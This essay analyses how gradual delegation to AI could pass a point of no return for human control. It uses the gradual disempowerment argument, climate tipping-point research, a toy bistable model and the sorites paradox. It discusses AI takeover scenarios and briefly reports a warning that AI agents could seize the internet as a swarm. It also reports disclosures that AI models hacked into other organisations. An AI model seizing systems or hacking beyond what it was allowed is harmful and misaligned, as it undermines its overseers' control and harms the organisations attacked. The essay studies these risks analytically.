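# Detecting a point of no return when the loss of reversibility is gradual

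## Why a gradual loss of control raises the question of a last chance to reverse

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Many accounts describe a sudden event, such as a system that escapes its restrictions and seizes power. Other accounts describe a slow process in which companies, governments and individuals hand tasks and decisions to AI a few at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, whether people passively cede control or AI systems actively undermine it.

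In a gradual loss of control, people could undo each step when they take it. A firm that gives its bookkeeping to a program in March can hire bookkeepers again in April. But after enough such steps, it may no longer be feasible to undo them all together, and it is hard to know when that point is near.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow version in detail. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them bit by bit. The paper begins by explaining why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep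 them educated and productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so firms mostly make what working people want to buy.

AI could remove this dependence step by step. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People who expect a skill to lose its value stop paying to learn it, which makes the skill even more likely to be automated. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes and can therefore give its citizens less attention. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems that spread ideas among themselves would weaken that limit.

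Kulveit and colleagues use the case of redistribution to show why a healthy institution might not correct a failing one. Suppose wages collapse and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. Citizens now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes, so the remedy for lost economic influence reduces their political influence. People gradually lose the means of correction along with the influence it was supposed to protect, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

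Prosperity might hide the gradual loss of control. Their paper includes a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until none remain for people. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone who judged the situation by wages would think it was going well for much of the process.

All this is a conceptual argument. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how far any country has moved along this path or show that there is a point past which recovery fails. They treat that as an open question, and one of their research priorities is to find the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They believe that people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

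### Four terms

The vocabulary of thresholds comes largely from the study of physical and ecological systems. A *stable state* is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. For example, an upright canoe tilts when a passenger leans over, then rocks back. A *driver* is the slowly changing condition that pushes the system. If the passengers pile luggage into the canoe bag by bag, the driver is the height of the pile. A *threshold* is the value of the driver at which the present stable state disappears. Once the pile is above a certain height, the canoe no longer rights itself, and any ripple will roll it over.

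A *point of no return* is the last moment when available actions could still restore the earlier state within an acceptable time and cost. A canoeist drifting towards a weir reaches it where hard paddling can only just bring the boat to the bank. This point is some way upstream of the weir's edge, nothing in the water marks it, and it is closer to the edge for a stronger paddler.

The point of no return can come before or after the threshold. An overloaded canoe may float for a few seconds before a ripple capsizes it, and passengers can still save it in that time by throwing bags overboard. But if they have tied the bags down, and untying them takes ten minutes while other people keep adding more, their last chance to save the canoe comes before the pile reaches its critical height.

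For AI, the driver would be the growing capability of AI systems, which leads people to delegate more to them. The stable state would be an economy and a government that go back to serving people after a shock. This comparison assumes that an economy and a government behave like the canoe, and that assumption needs evidence.

### Three ways to lose the possibility of reversal

In the simplest case, the cost of going back rises smoothly. A hospital that moved its scheduling to AI last month can return to human schedulers within a week or so. After five years it has to recruit and train them, and after fifteen it may have to redesign much of its work. There is a last date for going back only because the hospital's funders will pay no more than a certain sum, and a higher limit would make that date later. Competition lowers the sum that anyone will pay because, as Kulveit and colleagues point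 out, the incentive to get round a restriction on AI grows with the value the restriction sacrifices.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, allows for this case. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between extremely costly and impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead places 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, and sorts them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so they help to rank scenarios but can't be used to determine how much reliance on AI is too much.

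A different kind of failure occurs when the earlier stable state disappears. In a hypothetical country, the government has come to depend on taxes from AI companies and listens mainly to them. It has cut spending on schools because it no longer needs many skilled workers. If AI use then falls a little, the old arrangement does not return, because there are few skilled workers left to hire and tax. The same small reduction would have restored it ten years earlier, but the new arrangement now sustains itself. Rentier states make this example plausible, but they do not show that such a threshold exists for AI or where it would lie.

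Reversal can also fail because people and institutions have lost the ability to carry it out. Even if the old procedure is still on file and there is money to restore it, there may be nobody who remembers how to run it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report, initial findings suggest that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. These findings concern individual users, so they give little support to the claim that a ministry or a power company could become unable to recover its own skills.

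Political capacity might decay too. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025), an essay discussed on the web forum LessWrong, describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. A reader objected that will comes and goes, so its absence today cannot be a point of no return. The author replied that the essay described a more extreme case, a world so captive to AI that no independent will to govern remains. This is a fair reply, but it makes the point of no return much harder to recognise, because a government's unwillingness to act is hard to distinguish from inability when seen from outside.

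Detecting each of the three failures requires different evidence. Rising costs appear in budgets. A lost skill may go unnoticed until someone tries to work without AI. Slower recovery from small shocks might indicate that a stable state is vanishing, if the methods developed for lakes and climates also work here.

### The phrase in discussions of AI

Writers on AI have used the phrase "point of no return" since at least 2020, when the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used it in *The date of AI Takeover*, a post about career planning. People were asking whether they would have time to benefit from a long course of study before AI took over. He replied that the date that matters is when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which may be years before any AI holds political power.

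Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer keeps a very capable system confined, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The second example is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later described. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

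A few months later, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth would be a poor warning sign. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays. AI probably has to be cheaper than human workers to speed up the world economy, and firms need years to build factories and deal with regulation. But a single very expensive system might be able to become the power behind a political faction. So the point of no return could come years before the growth or years after it.

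Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonial conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, but it does show that a large shift of power can come before the growth later associated with it. He stood by the post in a later review, and wrote that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes before the growth.

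A reader of *The date of AI Takeover* compared the point of no return to the moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball. That moment depends on the net, because a stronger net can catch a faster ball. Kokotajlo agreed, and noted that his definition already referred to a "we" with a certain amount of influence to lose. A claim that AI has passed, or will soon pass, a point of no return is therefore incomplete unless it names who would act and with what means. Kokotajlo's definition also concerns preventing a future disaster, whereas in a gradual loss of control people may need to restore something they have already given up, which can be harder.

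### The warnings of 2026 and the sceptics

In September 2026, the idea that little time is left reached the general news. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reported on 14 September that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development. He warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing the internet as a swarm within six months to a year. Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had said he was resigning and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. In July, both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations.

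These warnings are mostly about fast failures. Amodei guesses that agents might gain a certain ability in six months to a year if companies do too little, but he doesn't estimate when a gradual loss of control would be complete. Such warnings date back to at least 1951, when, according to The Korea Times, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about present systems. It finds that they show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remain "unusually ambiguous". The report dates from February, before the July disclosures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, finds growing evidence of control-undermining capabilities and still calls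 them insufficient, but it cites the international report for this and so adds little independent support. Both judgements concern what AI systems could do against human control. A gradual handover requires systems that are good and cheap enough for people to prefer them, whether or not those systems could undermine human control.

Sceptics doubt the process itself, and some expect it to be slow. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. A slow spread gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but it also gives experienced staff more time to retire without successors.

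Others expect people to correct the process once it causes harm. Governments paid little attention to airport security before the attacks of September 2001, then tightened it drastically. A public that already distrusts AI may react before a disaster of that size. This is a good reply to the idea that people will lose control without ever reacting, but it assumes that the harm becomes visible while they can still respond. The decay of skills and institutions puts that in doubt.

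Expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, and some experts call it implausible, according to an account of the international report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Sceptics of the gradual version could point to the labour share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues cite and which held steady in the United States through a century of new machines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. The past century cannot confirm this forecast. The steady labour share does not refute it either, because a system can look steady until shortly before a threshold. Whether gradual loss of control has such a threshold depends on how the small steps affect one another.

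## How small steps can produce a point of no return

Small steps lead to a point of no return only if there is feedback, meaning that a change in the system causes more change in the same direction. The loss of skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe has this kind of feedback. Without feedback, the cost of reversal is the sum of the costs of reversing each step, as when a company replaces its translators one at a time and hiring back the last one costs no more than hiring back the first.

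### A system with two stable states

One of the simplest equations with a feedback of this kind is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The state of the system is x, the driver is r, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The middle term, x, is the feedback, which pushes the state further from zero. The last term, −x³, outweighs the feedback when x is far from zero, so the state can't grow without limit. Here, x represents how well a country's institutions serve its people, with 1 for well and −1 for badly, and r falls as AI systems become more capable and people delegate more to them. The equation is a textbook example, and none of its numbers come from data about AI.

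When r is 0, the state stays where it is if x − x³ = 0, which is true at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because x returns to them after a small disturbance. But from 0.01 the state climbs towards 1, and from −0.01 it falls to −1. So 0 is the *basin boundary*, the line between starting points that end in one stable state and those that end in the other. Everything above 0 is the *basin of attraction* of the upper state. After a small push away from a stable state, x covers about two thirds of the distance back in 0.5 time units, which serves as the normal recovery time.

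If r falls in small steps, with a wait after each one, the upper state is at 0.95 when r = −0.1, 0.88 at −0.2, 0.79 at −0.3 and 0.63 at −0.38. Each step lowers the state a little, and raising r again fully reverses the decline. Meanwhile, the basin boundary rises from 0 to 0.52, so the gap between it and the upper state shrinks. Recovery from small pushes also slows down, and most of the proposed warning signals rely on this.

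The upper state and the boundary meet at x = 0.577, where r is at its threshold of about −0.385. The next small step, to r = −0.39, is no bigger than the earlier ones, but it crosses the threshold. No stable state remains near x = 0.6, and x eventually falls to about −1.16.

### Hysteresis

If people notice the fall and undo the last step, returning r to −0.38, x rises only to −1.15. If they keep undoing steps until r is back at its starting value of 0, x is −1 instead of its original 1. They must push r above +0.385 before the lower state disappears and x returns to the upper one. This is *hysteresis*, in which the driver must move back past the value at which a change happened to reverse that change.

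When the driver is between −0.385 and +0.385, its value alone does not determine the state. Two countries could use the same amount of AI and have very different institutions because one of them had earlier used much more. Returning to the AI use of ten years ago might therefore restore very little.

The width of this range depends on the strength of the feedback. If the equation has 0.5x in place of x, the thresholds move in to about −0.136 and +0.136, and a much smaller reversal is enough. If the feedback term disappears, there is only one stable state for each value of r, and x follows r down and up again along the same path. A sceptic who expects people to adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier machines can accept the argument so far and reply that the feedbacks in a real economy are too weak to produce a second stable state. That dispute is about the strength of the feedback, which the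 equation cannot determine.

### The time left after the threshold

The system reaches the point of no return some time after r crosses the threshold. If x is at 1 and r drops suddenly from 0 to −0.45, which is 0.065 beyond the threshold, the upper state no longer exists, but x does not collapse at once. It moves very slowly near 0.577, where the stable state disappeared, because the two sides of the equation almost balance there. If y is the distance from 0.577, x changes at a rate close to −(0.065 + 1.73y²). It therefore takes roughly π/√(1.73 × 0.065), or about 9 time units, to pass through this region, compared with a normal recovery time of 0.5.

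In a numerical solution of the full equation, x takes 7.2 time units to fall from 1 to 0, and then only 1.5 more to reach −1. For more than half of the 7.2 units, x is between 0.75 and 0.4 and seems to be drifting. Setting r back to 0 while x is still above 0 saves the system, because x is still in the basin of the upper state. So if setting r back to 0 is the only action available, the point of no return comes 7.2 time units after the threshold.

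According to the same formula, cutting the excess to a quarter doubles the delay. In the series of small steps, the fatal one took r from −0.38 to −0.39. Undoing that step alone works for about 16 time units afterwards, and undoing all the steps at once works for about 8 more. The longer people wait, the larger the correction has to be, so a government that offers to reverse only its latest decision may be too late even when reversing all of them would still work.

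Climate researchers have studied this delay because the world may soon pass several thresholds. *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) runs simple models of four parts of the climate system through warming that rises past each threshold, peaks, and settles at 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. One model represents the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, with a threshold set at 4 °C of warming. In the first run, warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle. The circulation dropped from 9 units of flow to 2 and stayed there. In the second run, warming peaked at 6 °C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened strongly and then recovered.

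The larger overshoot did less damage because it was shorter. The rule behind this is that a system escapes if

χ < 16τ²/tₑ²

where χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which warming finally settles, tₑ is the time spent beyond the threshold, and τ is the system's own recovery time. To stay twice as long beyond the threshold, the world has to keep the overshoot to a quarter of the size. The mathematics assumes an overshoot shaped like a parabola, but the rule agreed well with the numerical runs for all four models.

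The time this gives depends mostly on τ. In the models, ice caps and the AMOC respond slowly and survive overshoots of several centuries, while the Indian summer monsoon and the Amazon forest respond quickly and survive overshoots of only decades or even years. Ritchie and colleagues compare two warming paths. If warming peaks at 3.5 °C and takes 350 years to settle, the ice cap disappears and the forest survives. If it peaks at 5 °C and settles in 120 years, the forest dies and the ice cap survives. Neither the peak temperature nor the time spent above a limit is enough on its own to identify the safer path.

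They conclude that a slow system reaches its point of no return some way beyond the threshold, at a distance that depends on the system's timescale, how fast warming can be reduced and the level at which warming settles. Available technology may limit how fast temperatures can fall, so a path with a high peak and a quick return may not be achievable.

These results come from very simple models, most of them with a single timescale, and the thresholds are assumptions taken from earlier work. The models also treat the four systems separately, although in reality the collapse of one could lower the threshold of another. Steven Lade, who did not work on the paper, said in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that people could misread it as permission to wait a century or more. Peter Cox, a co-author, instead concluded that it is always worth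 trying to slow and reverse climate change.

Both readings apply to human control over AI. If institutions change as slowly as school systems and legal codes usually do, a country that has passed a threshold might have years to turn back. If AI speeds up institutional change, τ is small and the time left is short. Crossing the threshold doesn't prove that it is too late in either case, so it is a poor reason to give up.

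### Defining the point of no return by the available means

*Viability theory*, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin, provides a formal definition of a point of no return. It studies which states allow a system to stay within chosen limits or reach a chosen goal. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) defines the *capture basin* of a target as the set of points from which the system reaches the target in finite time. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) uses the version for systems that people can influence, in which a state belongs to the capture basin if at least one permitted course of action leads from it to the target. "Finite time" could mean a thousand years, so a practical definition adds a deadline. The point of no return is then the moment when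 the system leaves the capture basin defined by the chosen target, the permitted actions and the deadline.

To apply this to the equation, let the target be any x above 0.7, and suppose people can raise r at any moment, but only up to a certain limit. As before, x starts at 1 and r has just dropped to −0.45. The table shows the last moment to act if there is no deadline.

| Highest r that people can reach | Return fails once x is below | Last moment to act, in time units after the drop |
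|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.34 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.34 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | no limit | none |

The system, the threshold and the fall are the same in every row. Only the means differ, and they determine whether there is a point of no return and when it comes. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.3 delays it by only 0.6 time units, because x is falling fast by then. With a limit above 0.385, there is no point of no return.

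The same holds after the fall. With x at −1, raising r to 0.3 lifts the state only to −0.79, where it stays in the lower basin. Raising r to 0.5 destroys the lower state, and x climbs back above 0.7 in about 6 time units. Once x has passed 0, people can return r to 0 and the system will still settle in the upper state. But if the deadline is 3 time units, even raising r to 0.5 is too slow. Two observers can therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it has passed the point of no return, because one of them thinks people would accept a longer or harsher correction.

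Kittel and colleagues explain their scheme with ducklings on a river. In the nest, the ducklings are safe without any effort. In calm water they can swim against the current, but they cannot swim back up a waterfall. Some pools below the first waterfalls are still good places to live, as long as the ducklings never stop swimming. Kittel and colleagues call such a pool a backwater. Trenches lie further down, and no permitted action ever leads from a trench back to the desirable part of the river.

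There are therefore at least two points of no return, and they can be far apart. The first comes when people can no longer return to an acceptable condition that sustains itself, and the second when they can no longer return to any acceptable condition. In the equation, a country is in a backwater if r would sink to −0.45 whenever people stopped working to hold it higher, so it can stay near the upper state only through constant effort. This may be the more realistic picture for AI, since AI systems are unlikely to become less capable on their own. A country might then keep human control for decades through rules, training and oversight, though it could no longer relax them.

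### When the means shrink with the state

In the table, people can raise r just as far after the fall as before it. According to the argument about gradual loss of control, they could not. In the redistribution case of Kulveit and colleagues, the means of correction shrink along with people's influence, so the limit on r would depend on x. Kittel and colleagues leave out such a dependence to simplify their notation, but they note that the method extends to it easily.

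Suppose, for instance, that the highest r that people can reach is 0.25 + 0.25x. While institutions work well and x is 1, people can raise r to 0.5. At x = 0 they can raise it only to 0.25, and at x = −1 only to 0. If they use everything they have at every moment, the equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.25 + 1.25x − x³

This has stable states at 1.21 and −1 and a basin boundary at −0.21. A society recovers if it starts to act while x is above −0.21, but if x is already below that, it falls to −1 even at full effort. In the example of the sudden drop, the last moment to act comes at 7.6 time units.

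With a constant limit of 0.5 there was no point of no return, but now there is one again, even though the people in this example were just as strong at the start. Someone who measured their strength while x was at 1 would have correctly found that they could raise r to 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.385, but wrongly concluded that they could reverse any fall. For human control over AI, this means that evidence of present strength, such as a parliament's power to ban a product today, does not show that the same power will exist when people need it. How quickly that power declines as control weakens is an empirical question, and the straight line in this example is only an assumption.

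### Delays and the last date to start

In the examples so far, people could change r immediately. Real corrections take time, and a long enough delay moves the point of no return to before the threshold. Suppose r falls steadily by 0.01 per time unit, and a decision to set it back to 0 takes effect 30 time units later. The decision then has to be made by the time r reaches about −0.17. At that point x is still about 0.9, and the threshold is more than 20 time units away. If people wait until r reaches −0.3, which still looks safe, x will have fallen below 0 before their decision takes effect.

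Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) included this kind of delay in a climate calculation in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*. They combined viability theory with a list of permitted ways to cut greenhouse gases. For a given path of rising emissions, they looked for the first year in which even the steepest permitted cut would not give a chosen probability of keeping warming within the limit.

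They first tried the method on a simple model of the Earth's heat balance, in one version with a single stable temperature and in another with two. For the three emission paths that had a point of no return, it came four to seven years earlier in the version with two stable temperatures, for example in 2088 instead of 2095. The version with one stable temperature also had a point of no return, because a system can have one without any threshold if the target is strict and the means of meeting it are limited. The length of time society would tolerate exceeding the limit mattered more here than the second stable temperature. The 2088 date assumed that society would accept 20 years above the limit. Accepting none moved the date to 2071, and accepting 50 moved it to 2116.

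Van Zalinge and colleagues compared two kinds of control in a more detailed climate model. If people could directly control the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, the point of no return came around 2050. If they could control only emissions, it came between 2022 and 2029, depending on the path, because carbon dioxide stays in the air long after its release. The researchers warn against attaching much importance to the exact years, since the model is highly idealised. A similar gap is likely with AI, because a government can limit new deployments more easily than it can reduce existing dependence.

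Some of the same researchers then made a more realistic calculation. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, asked in which year, at the latest, the world had to start cutting emissions to keep warming below 1.5 °C or 2 °C in 2100. They fitted a small model of carbon and temperature to the results of many large climate models, and added random terms that reproduced the disagreement among them. Fossil emissions grow by 1% a year in their scenarios until action starts. From then on, the share of renewable energy rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year until emissions reach zero. As an outer limit, they included the extreme case in which all emissions stop at once. For a 67% chance of meeting the target, they found these dates:

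| Action | Latest start for 1.5 °C | Latest start for 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises by 2 points a year | 2018 | 2035 |
| Renewable share rises by 5 points a year | 2027 | 2045 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2034 | 2051 |

The dates depend heavily on policy choices and on how much risk is acceptable. Requiring a 95% chance of staying below 2 °C moves the latest start for the slowest policy from 2035 to 2022. For a 95% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, it was already too late. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century would delay the deadline by about 6 to 10 years. Aengenheyster and colleagues describe the dates as robust to within a few years, but in their sensitivity test, changing one parameter by at most 10% moved the date by as much as eight years in one direction. That parameter scales up the warming effect of carbon dioxide to allow for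 other gases.

An earlier calculation by the climate scientist Thomas Stocker, published in 2013, included neither random terms nor removal of carbon dioxide. With emissions falling by 5% a year, it put 1.5 °C already out of reach and 2 °C out of reach after 2017. The newer calculation gives later dates for 2 °C because the two differ in what they count as action and as success, not because the climate had become safer in five years.

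These dates are now outdated, because they all start from the emissions and energy mix of 2015, and the first one in the table passed in the year of publication. Later assessments mostly give a remaining carbon budget instead, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given chance of meeting a target. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that the budget from the start of 2020 was 400 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and 1,150 billion tonnes for the same chance of limiting it to 2 °C.

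A budget is easier to update than a date, and it does not require anyone to guess how fast governments will act. But it cannot entirely replace the date because, as Aengenheyster and colleagues note, the point of no return depends on how quickly emissions can fall, while a budget does not. A country with a large budget left but no way to cut emissions quickly may already have missed its last chance to stay within that budget.

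## The objection that no single step marks the loss of reversibility

Climate researchers can calculate a last date for action because their models contain a definite target and list of permitted measures. A sceptic could object that a gradual handover of tasks to AI has no such date. Each step is tiny, so no single step could make a reversible situation irreversible, and therefore there is no point of no return to detect.

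To make the objection exact, imagine a society that hands 1,000 tasks to AI one at a time. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

- *Starting premise:* reversal is feasible when the society has handed over no tasks.
- *Step premise:* if reversal is feasible after n tasks, it is also feasible after n + 1.
- *Conclusion:* reversal is feasible after all 1,000 tasks.

The step premise is hard to reject, because a society that could take back 412 tasks could surely take back 413. But applying it 1,000 times leads from the starting premise to the conclusion.

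This objection is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it is usually credited to the 4th-century BC Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that even a million grains do not make a heap. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the everyday example of an unwelcome job that someone could always just as well do tomorrow.

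The same reasoning works in the opposite direction. If reversal is infeasible after 1,000 tasks, and giving back one task never makes the difference, then reversal is infeasible after 999, after 998, and finally after none. So the argument would prove both that the society never loses the ability to reverse and that it never had it. The step premise also implies that if reversal is feasible after one task, it is feasible after 1,000. Few people who accept the small steps would accept this large one. The logician George Boolos pointed out this kind of problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains with the example of childhood.

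A sorites series needs a first case that clearly has the property, a last case that clearly lacks it, and neighbours that barely differ. The handover of tasks may not be such a series. If the economy has no feedback that produces two stable states, people might be able to take back all 1,000 tasks, and then the conclusion is true. The tasks may also be unequal. Handing over command of the police could matter more than handing over 300 office jobs, and that step would stand out. But if every step is small and reversal is clearly infeasible at the end, something must be wrong with the argument. Most philosophers who work on vagueness blame the step premise.

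### Why the step premise fails

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, summarises it in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) as the claim that a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. If they are right, the step premise is false at one exact point. For example, reversal might be feasible after 412 tasks and infeasible after 413.

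Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error. People's grasp of a word such as "feasible" is inexact, so they can know that it applies to one case only if it also applies to cases that barely differ. If 412 is the last feasible case, someone who calls it feasible is right by luck and doesn't know that it is feasible. So whenever people know that reversal is feasible after n tasks, it is still feasible after n + 1. A society that took each further step only while it knew that it could reverse the earlier ones would therefore stop in time. But people often think they know such things when they don't, and on Williamson's explanation the limits of clear cases are themselves unclear.

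Under epistemicism, each step also has a small probability of being the fatal one. If exactly one of the 1,000 tasks is fatal and nobody has any idea which, the probability is 1 in 1,000 for each. Anyone who rounds this down to zero for every task has concluded that no task is fatal, even though the rounding seems harmless for any single task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake with someone who bets against every step in turn and must lose one of the bets, even if nobody can say which.

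Many philosophers can't believe that the loose everyday use of a word fixes a boundary at exactly 412. But Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, credits this "bizarre-seeming" view with showing that the absence of a sharp boundary is a theory about how people use vague words, not something they observe. Similarly, in the objection about AI, people observe that they can't identify the step that ends reversibility. The further claim that there is no such step needs its own argument.

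Supervaluationists, by contrast, think that the meaning of a vague word is incomplete. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) gives the standard account. People could make "feasible" precise in many ways that fit its present meaning, for instance by setting different limits on cost. A sentence is true if it is true under all of these definitions, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Under each definition, there is a last task after which reversal is feasible, so the step premise is false under all of them. But that task may be the 350th under one definition and the 500th under another. It is therefore true that some step ends the feasibility of reversal, but not true of any particular step that it does so.

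So a warning can be true without naming a step. If every acceptable meaning of "feasible" puts the boundary between the 300th and the 600th task, it is true that reversal will become infeasible somewhere in that range, and that after 700 tasks it is too late. It is not true that the 412th task is the one that makes reversal infeasible. It is true, however, that if reversal is infeasible after 412 tasks, it is infeasible after 413, because this holds on every acceptable meaning. Fine calls such a logical link between unclear statements a "penumbral connection".

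This solution uses the word "some" oddly. Supervaluationists assert that some step is the last feasible one, then add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold. Critics doubt that they can consistently say both. Fine later proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than a single case.

Degree theorists allow a sentence to be partly true. Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh proposed replacing "true" and "false" with a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the truth of "reversal is feasible" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 1,000 tasks. Under a standard rule for such logics, if the "then" part of a conditional is less true than the "if" part, the conditional falls short of full truth by the difference. Each instance of the step premise is then true to degree 0.999, which would explain why each one looks acceptable. The 1,000 shortfalls of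 0.001 add up to 1, so the conclusion can be completely false. Degree theorists disagree about whether the argument is invalid, or valid with premises that are not quite true.

On this account, a warning would give a reading on a scale, like a fuel gauge, instead of going off at one point. But someone has to justify the readings, and nothing in the example justifies an even fall from 1 to 0. An exact scale also replaces one suspiciously sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between truth to degree 0.4 and anything less. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A single scale also may not suit reversibility. If one country has kept its skilled staff but lost its legal powers, and another has done the opposite, there may be no fact about which is closer to the point of no return.

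### A hidden boundary

These theories explain what goes wrong when the difficulty comes from the vagueness of "feasible", but it may also come from how the physical system behaves. Fine gives the example of a camel. The claim that if n straws do not break its back, then n + 1 straws won't either, sounds just like the step premise. It fails because the back breaks at a particular straw, however arbitrary the number may seem, and not because any word is vague.

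The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are unclear only under certain means of inquiry from cases that are unclear under any. For example, murder investigations sometimes stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. No such discovery could settle how many grains make a heap.

The model with two stable states has a boundary like the camel's. Suppose the society hands over some tasks and then takes them all back at once, which returns the driver r to 0. Its institutions recover if their state x is above 0 at that point and collapse if it is below. Suppose also that x starts at 0.999 and each task lowers it by 0.002. After 499 tasks, x is 0.001, and a full reversal brings it back up to 1. After 500 tasks, x is −0.001 and sinks to −1 despite the same reversal, so the step premise is false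 for n = 499.

The 500th task lowers x by exactly as much as every other task, and anyone who measured x to the nearest hundredth would record zero both before and after it. Even after the reversal, the two outcomes separate slowly, with both values of x staying within 0.1 of zero for 4.6 time units, about nine times the normal recovery time. The 500th task ends reversibility only because 499 others came before it. If the society had handed over the tasks in another order, a different task would have done so.

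So the objection does not rule out a boundary here, though it is right that nobody could find the boundary by inspecting the steps one by one.

### A boundary blurred by chance

Real institutions also go through recessions, scandals and close elections. Small random pushes added to the equation can represent these events. On their own, the pushes would move x by about 0.1 in a typical time unit. The society counts as recovered if x reaches 1 before it reaches −1. With the pushes included, a society that reverses course at x = 0.001 might still collapse, and one that does so at x = −0.001 might still recover.

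| Tasks handed over before the reversal | x at that moment | Outcome without shocks | Chance of recovery with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.199 | recovery | over 99% |
| 450 | 0.099 | recovery | 92% |
| 475 | 0.049 | recovery | 75% |
| 499 | 0.001 | recovery | 51% |
| 500 | −0.001 | collapse | 49% |
| 525 | −0.051 | collapse | 24% |
| 550 | −0.101 | collapse | 8% |
| 600 | −0.201 | collapse | under 1% |

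Without shocks, the 500th task turns certain recovery into certain collapse, but with shocks it lowers the chance of recovery by about one percentage point, and the tasks just before and after it have nearly the same effect. No single task is then decisive, although the 100 tasks between the 450th and the 550th together reduce the chance from 92% to 8%. If the society reverses course after 480 tasks and still collapses, the collapse can't be attributed to any particular one of them.

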